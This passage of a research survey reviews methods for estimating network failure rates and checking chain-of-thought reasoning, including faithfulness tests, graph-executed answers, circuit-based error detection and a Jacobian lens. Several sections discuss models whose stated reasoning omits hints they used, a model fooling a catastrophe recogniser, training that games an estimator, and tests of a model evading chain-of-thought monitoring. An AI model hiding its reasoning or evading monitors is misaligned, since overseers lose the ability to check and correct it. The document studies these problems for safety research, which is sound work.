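ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a clearer target, the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output by running it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. Under the principle, there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network's parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. ARC hopes that an algorithm that always matches sampling would do much better than sampling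 on trained networks, because they have more structure to use.

Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. An algorithm that reasons only from structure may count those 100 inputs, but its estimate stays close to 0 until someone gives it a reason to think the other inputs are similar. Reasoning from structure can, however, greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, measuring them separately takes about three million samples, while observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸.

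To keep an explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC splits the input into a randomly chosen context and a remainder, and requires good estimates of the average for a typical context. This works because a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

One might also object that nobody can check whether the explanation is true. ARC replies that another algorithm would build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself, and that the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. Requiring checkable explanations would multiply the permitted running time by the size of the parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Users would therefore have to trust the procedure that produced the explanation, and a guarantee that holds on average over training runs gives little assurance about the particular model someone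 wants to deploy.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from inputs that independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiments.) If a neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, the variance of its input is 3² + 4² = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. The neuron's average output after ReLU is about 0.399 times the standard deviation, or 1.99. This calculation doesn't require running the network on any inputs.

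After the first ReLU, the values no longer follow a bell curve, and neurons that share inputs can be correlated. The algorithm therefore passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones describe departures from a joint bell curve. Tracking more orders takes more computation but reduces the error in wide networks.

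For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed depth, the method beats sampling if the network is wide enough, but the proof assumes polynomial activation functions and averages over random weights.

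The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, its relative error stayed below 30% even for events 100 times too rare to detect reliably with that many samples. In a test of training, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because its guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. Most of its running time also goes to steps that account for few of the operations counted, a problem Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

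### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Training creates structure that these algorithms don't yet handle, even in very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update their neurons at each step.

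The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network's output depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, comparing the weights shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so errors occur only when the numbers are nearly equal. The error rate calculated this way is very close to the measured one. The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation done in training, and therefore considers the explanation a full understanding of the network.

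This approach doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

ARC couldn't adequately estimate the accuracy of a trained network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the network's 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and others track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But this partial account wasn't enough to estimate the trained network's accuracy, because most of the remaining neurons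 have dense connections and the errors in the approximations grow with the complexity of the neurons. Testing the network on a sample of 1,000 random lists would usually measure its accuracy to within about a percentage point. ARC says that matching sampling would be a major breakthrough.

### Errors without warning

Unlike a sound bound, a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong with no sign of it in the calculation. If nobody had noticed that the two features always fire together, the estimate of 0.01% would have been 100 times too low. ARC hopes to make such errors unlikely by searching thoroughly for structure, but there is no general test for whether a search has been thorough enough. Comparing estimates with samples can expose errors in the estimates for common events, but not for events too rare to appear in the samples.

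Unlike a proof, an estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about every interaction, so it could remain informative where a proof would guarantee almost nothing. It can also guide training. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. But training can lower the estimate without making the model safer, by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it. So far, its methods can't match sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters.

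The plan also depends on a program that recognises catastrophic outputs. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the program could fool it, and is working on that problem separately. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

Even if the bet succeeds, ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, because it is written for an algorithm. An auditor could use it to estimate how often a model reveals a password, but might still not know what rule the model follows when it does.

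## Checking the reasoning behind a single answer

An estimate of how often a model fails doesn't explain any particular answer, but the model's chain of thought often provides evidence about it. Suppose a model is asked to add 17 and 25 and double the result, and writes "17+25=42, doubled is 84". We can ask whether this written argument is valid, whether the answer depended on it, and which internal computation produced the answer.

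A good result on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The argument above is valid, but the answer 84 might have been fixed before the model wrote the first sum. If the model had written "17+25=43, doubled is 86", the argument would be invalid, but the answer might still depend on it completely.

### What a proof assistant can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. It can confirm that 17+25=42 and that twice 42 is 84. Someone first has to translate the question and the argument into the program's language, and if the question is mistranslated, a valid proof may answer the wrong question. The program checks only the written argument, and would give the same result if a person had written it. It can't establish whether the model's answer depended on that argument, or how the network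 computed the answer.

Arguments in ordinary prose are often too loose to translate into formal logic. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the checker instead. It arranges the argument as a graph, with arrows that run from premises to conclusions and never form a loop. The model checks each statement against premises it has already accepted, and stops at the first error. It can check a calculation one arithmetic step at a time, but it checks prose a whole paragraph at a time, because picking out the exact premises of each sentence is unreliable. Breaking up an argument helps locate a mistake, but the checker can be wrong too, so its approval isn't a proof.

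### Editing the written steps

A tester can check whether the answer depends on the text by changing the text and letting the model finish it. In the example, the tester changes the opening to "17+25=43, doubled is" and sees whether the model continues with 86. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the tester replaces a written number instead of an activation.

| The model continues with | What this supports | What it leaves open |
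|---|---|---|
| 86 | The model used the written 43 | How the network doubled it, and how it originally got 42 |
| 84 | The answer didn't follow the written 43 | Whether the model ignored the number, or detected the error and silently recalculated |
| A correction, then 84 | The model read the number and compared it with the question | Whether the answer depends on the text when the text contains no error |
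| Another number, such as 85 | The edit probably affected the answer | Whether the model combined two calculations, or the false sum merely disrupted it |

Even the clearest result, 86, only shows how the model handled the edited text. With the original text, the written sum and a direct calculation from the question both lead to 84, so the model could have used either or both. Comparing probabilities is more informative than comparing single answers. If the edit raised the probability of 86 from almost zero to 60% and left 84 at 40%, the written number would clearly affect the answer, but so would something else. The tester can also leave "17+25=42" alone and change the 25 in the question to 26. The model would then answer 84 if it used the written sum, or 86 if it calculated from the question.

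*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these two routes with a diagram. On the faithful route, the prompt influences the chain of thought, which influences the answer. On the other, the prompt influences the answer directly. A chain of thought is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The text "17+25=42" could be sufficient without being necessary, because it predicts the answer 84 well even if the model calculates 84 directly from the question.

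*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews several other ways to interfere with the text. Researchers can ask for an answer with no reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, although the model might still use written steps when it has them. They can also replace the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens. If the answer stays the same, the words didn't matter, but the extra tokens could still have helped by giving the network more positions to compute at. Or they can paraphrase the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer. If it does, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader wouldn't see.

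### Why published rates disagree

Many studies measure faithfulness with hints. A researcher adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, finds the cases where it changes the model's answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

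The two ranges barely conflict, because they come from different models and tests. The choice of hint matters too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint, an appeal to the user's opinion, and one set of multiple-choice questions. Evidence on the effect of model size is also mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites tests using edited reasoning as evidence that larger models may be less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models generally scored higher in tests of this kind.

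If a hint influences a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain of thought is incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also treats the omission as a sign of a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, but it need not be one. A hint that the answer is B might lead the model to write an argument for B without mentioning the hint, and the answer might then depend entirely on that argument. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to edit the argument as well as check whether it mentions the hint.

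*Position* (2026) describes a test of the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive. The researcher changes those factors in a new prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, raising the income should change the decision. If it doesn't, the stated reason was at best part of the explanation.

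Researchers also disagree about what a chain of thought is for. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Emmons and colleagues and Von Arx found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Levy and colleagues regard the text as a computational state stored outside the model, not mainly as a message to a reader. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning can be "performative", because models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible if a model relies on its text for hard problems but not for easy ones. In that case, an average over all problems would not accurately describe either kind.

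The text's influence on the answer can also vary within one chain of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and measured the change in the answer's lead over the alternatives. Steps stopped having an effect at about 70–85% of the chain's length. A tester who edited only the last few steps would therefore conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, even though edits to earlier steps might suggest the opposite. *Thought Anchors* estimated each sentence's importance from 100 sampled continuations and identified sentences that plan or backtrack as the influential ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* argues that most tests score a whole response or model, so they can't establish what a particular step did.

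Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a behaviour by reading the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its chain of thought omits key factors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often the model does so in ordinary use. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

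Some of the public concern was about Astra's architecture, which uses looped transformers, according to Fortune (2026). These pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can compute more between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. They said the technique didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

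### Answers that a program computes from a graph

Developers can guarantee that an answer depends on the written reasoning by having an ordinary program compute the answer from that reasoning. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write a graph instead of free text. For the running example, the graph would have nodes for the constants 17, 25 and 2, a node that adds the first two, and a node that multiplies the sum by 2. A program executes the nodes in order and returns the value of the last one. If someone changes the 25 to 26, the program always returns 86.

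Senatorov and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, first on example graphs and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 graphs for each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. On arithmetic problems, a graph earns up to 2 points for valid structure and 3 for the right result, plus points for sharing intermediate values with a reference graph.

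On iGSM, a set of artificially generated word problems, models trained on graphs averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 49% for models trained on free-text solutions. The graph-trained models also did better on two sets of logical proofs and on altered school problems, but much worse on competition mathematics, where they scored 19% against 61% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that memorised solutions help free-text methods on competition problems. The graph method also suits only problems that break down into explicit operations.

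The guarantee applies only after the network has generated the graph. It doesn't cover how the network selected the nodes, so a network that had already computed 84 could generate a graph designed to produce it. A graph can also run correctly but misrepresent the question. On the altered school problems, wrong operations or formulas accounted for 72–87% of failures.

Senatorov and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on its graph when it has to write the answer itself. They trained versions that state an answer after the graph, and rewarded answers that matched the result of executing it. They then changed a node or an operation and asked for a new answer. A model passed only if its answers matched the executed graph both before and after the change. The average pass rates were 48.2% on iGSM, 40.2% on competition mathematics and 52.4% on true-or-false logic questions. Reinforcement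 learning raised all three rates, but the models still failed the test about half the time or more. All the scores compared come from models that write graphs, so they don't establish that graphs are more faithful than free text.

The pass rate was exactly zero on the altered school problems, in which the prompt redefines the arithmetic symbols so that "+" might mean "add the numbers, then subtract 2". Under the new definitions, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.29% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time. Its stated answers matched those of the original problems 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model writes a good graph and then answers from memory, and a separate test suggests that it had seen some of the original problems in training.

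Another possible explanation is that the model read the graph but used ordinary arithmetic, which also gives the original answer. Suppose the graph adds 17 and 25 under the altered rule, and a tester changes the 17 to 18. Executing the graph under the altered rule now gives 41, ordinary addition gives 43, and a memorised answer would still be 42. The test counts both 42 and 43 as failures, although a model that answers 43 has followed the graph and only misread the symbol. The zero therefore proves that the model didn't follow the new rules, but not that it ignored the graph.

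### Predicting errors from internal activity

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a mistake in the network's own computation, which editing text and executing graphs do not examine. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), replaces each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once. For each written step, they build an attribution graph at the step's last token and keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

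They then summarise each graph as a list of statistics of three kinds:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the next-token prediction;
- the strength and influence of the active features, and their distribution across layers;
- the shape of the graph, such as its density and the shortest path from the input to the output.

A standard classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns from labelled examples to predict whether a step is wrong.

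Zhao and colleagues generated logical expressions using "and", "or" and "not", and arithmetic expressions using single-digit numbers. Each expression had 3 to 10 operators, and the model solved it step by step. They also used the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. For the generated problems, they kept a label only if a larger language model and a programmed check agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be correct in itself and still build on a false result.

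Wrong steps made up 0.2% of 126,624 Boolean steps, 1.2% of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of 8,737 GSM8K steps. The table gives the percentage chance that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. The baselines include ten methods that use the output probabilities or the model's activations directly.

| Method and training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
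|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV trained on Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

CRV beat every baseline when its training and test problems were of the same kind. It transferred poorly to other kinds, and twice did worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds recovered most of the loss, but a user would still need labelled mistakes from each new kind of problem. The scores on Boolean problems are based on only about 50 wrong steps, because Zhao and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data.

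CRV scored 92.5 on arithmetic, but errors are so rare that catching most of them would mean flagging many more correct steps than wrong ones. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV had to flag 37.1% of the correct ones, compared with 63.3% for the best baseline. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. CRV would catch 114 of these and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error.

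Zhao and colleagues also corrected two mistakes by changing single features. For 7×((5+9)+7), the model found that 5+9=14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first, and answered 105. CRV flagged the wrong step, and the researchers traced the error to a strongly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21, multiplied by 7 and got the right answer, 147. For −(5+(4×9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

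These corrections show that the features affect which operation the model writes next, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the mistakes. Suppressing a feature that promotes multiplication just before the output may do little more than make the word "multiply" less likely. Zhao and colleagues present the corrections as a proof of concept and don't report how often such a change works or would spoil a correct step.

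### Predicting an error without verifying the reasoning

CRV uses evidence from inside the network, but it predicts whether the written step is correct. Its training labels come from the text, so two models that correctly added 17 and 25 by different methods would both get the label "correct", and the classifier would not be trained to distinguish the two methods. For arithmetic, a calculator can make the same check without false alarms.

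The timing of the graphs also makes it uncertain what the classifier detects. By a step's last token, the mistake is already in the text, so the classifier may be responding partly to how the model processes a false statement, not just to the computation that produced it. Zhao and colleagues also tried building each graph at the end of the previous step. The score fell from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic and from 75.9 to 68.7 on Boolean problems, but rose slightly to 70.3 on the word problems in GSM8K. On word problems, the graphs may therefore reflect the difficulty of the coming step, which would help to predict errors without showing how they happen.

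The statistics about the graph's shape contributed least. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score by only 1.6 points, while removing the statistics about active features lowered it by 4.2. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier works with summaries and doesn't check whether, for instance, an addition feature is active when the model adds. Such a check would be closer to verification, because it would compare the computation with a specification of the step. They also say that CRV takes far too much computation for routine use, and that they tested only one model.

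The usual doubts about replacement networks also apply. The graphs describe the version of Llama with transcoders, but the original model wrote the chains of thought. CRV can still help find steps that deserve a closer look, since a warning can be accurate even if the graph doesn't faithfully explain the original model's computation.

### Reading steps that the model does not write

A model can also reason through steps that it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

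J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position. The derivative describes how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts keeps the effects that an activation typically has and removes those specific to one text. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and convert it into word probabilities with the model's usual unembedding matrix.

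Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, although the model wrote neither. On a scale that puts the last layer at 100, 21 first ranked first at around layer 71, 42 did so about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Further experiments that replaced activations at different depths confirmed that these layers matter to the calculation.

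They also changed intermediate steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require one unstated fact, such replacements produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

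One objection is that the "ant" component might already contain some "6", which would change the answer without any intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that later layers use the animal to find the number.

These exchanges test the internal computation more directly than editing text does. In the running example, a tester could have the model answer without writing any steps, look for 42 in the lens, and exchange it for 43. An answer of 86 would be good evidence that the network doubles an internal value of 42. However, the exchange may not work well with numbers. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, exchanges worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee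 and colleagues say that the model may process small numbers differently, or that the lens may not match the form in which it stores them.

A word's appearance in the lens doesn't show that the model uses it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

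A word's absence from the lens isn't conclusive either. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no number appeared in the lens until a question required the count. Anthropic, where the research took place, says that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve the representations the lens picks out.

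In an experiment that connects these unwritten steps to the chain of thought, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest words in the lens while the model solved GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. This supports the view that models depend on written reasoning when a problem is hard enough, but the experiment measured average accuracy, so it can't show that a particular answer depended on a particular step.

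The main results come from Anthropic's own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to one token, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. It also doesn't show how concepts relate. A list containing 42 and 84 could come from a model that doubles 42, or from one that calculates 34+50 and represents 42 without using it.
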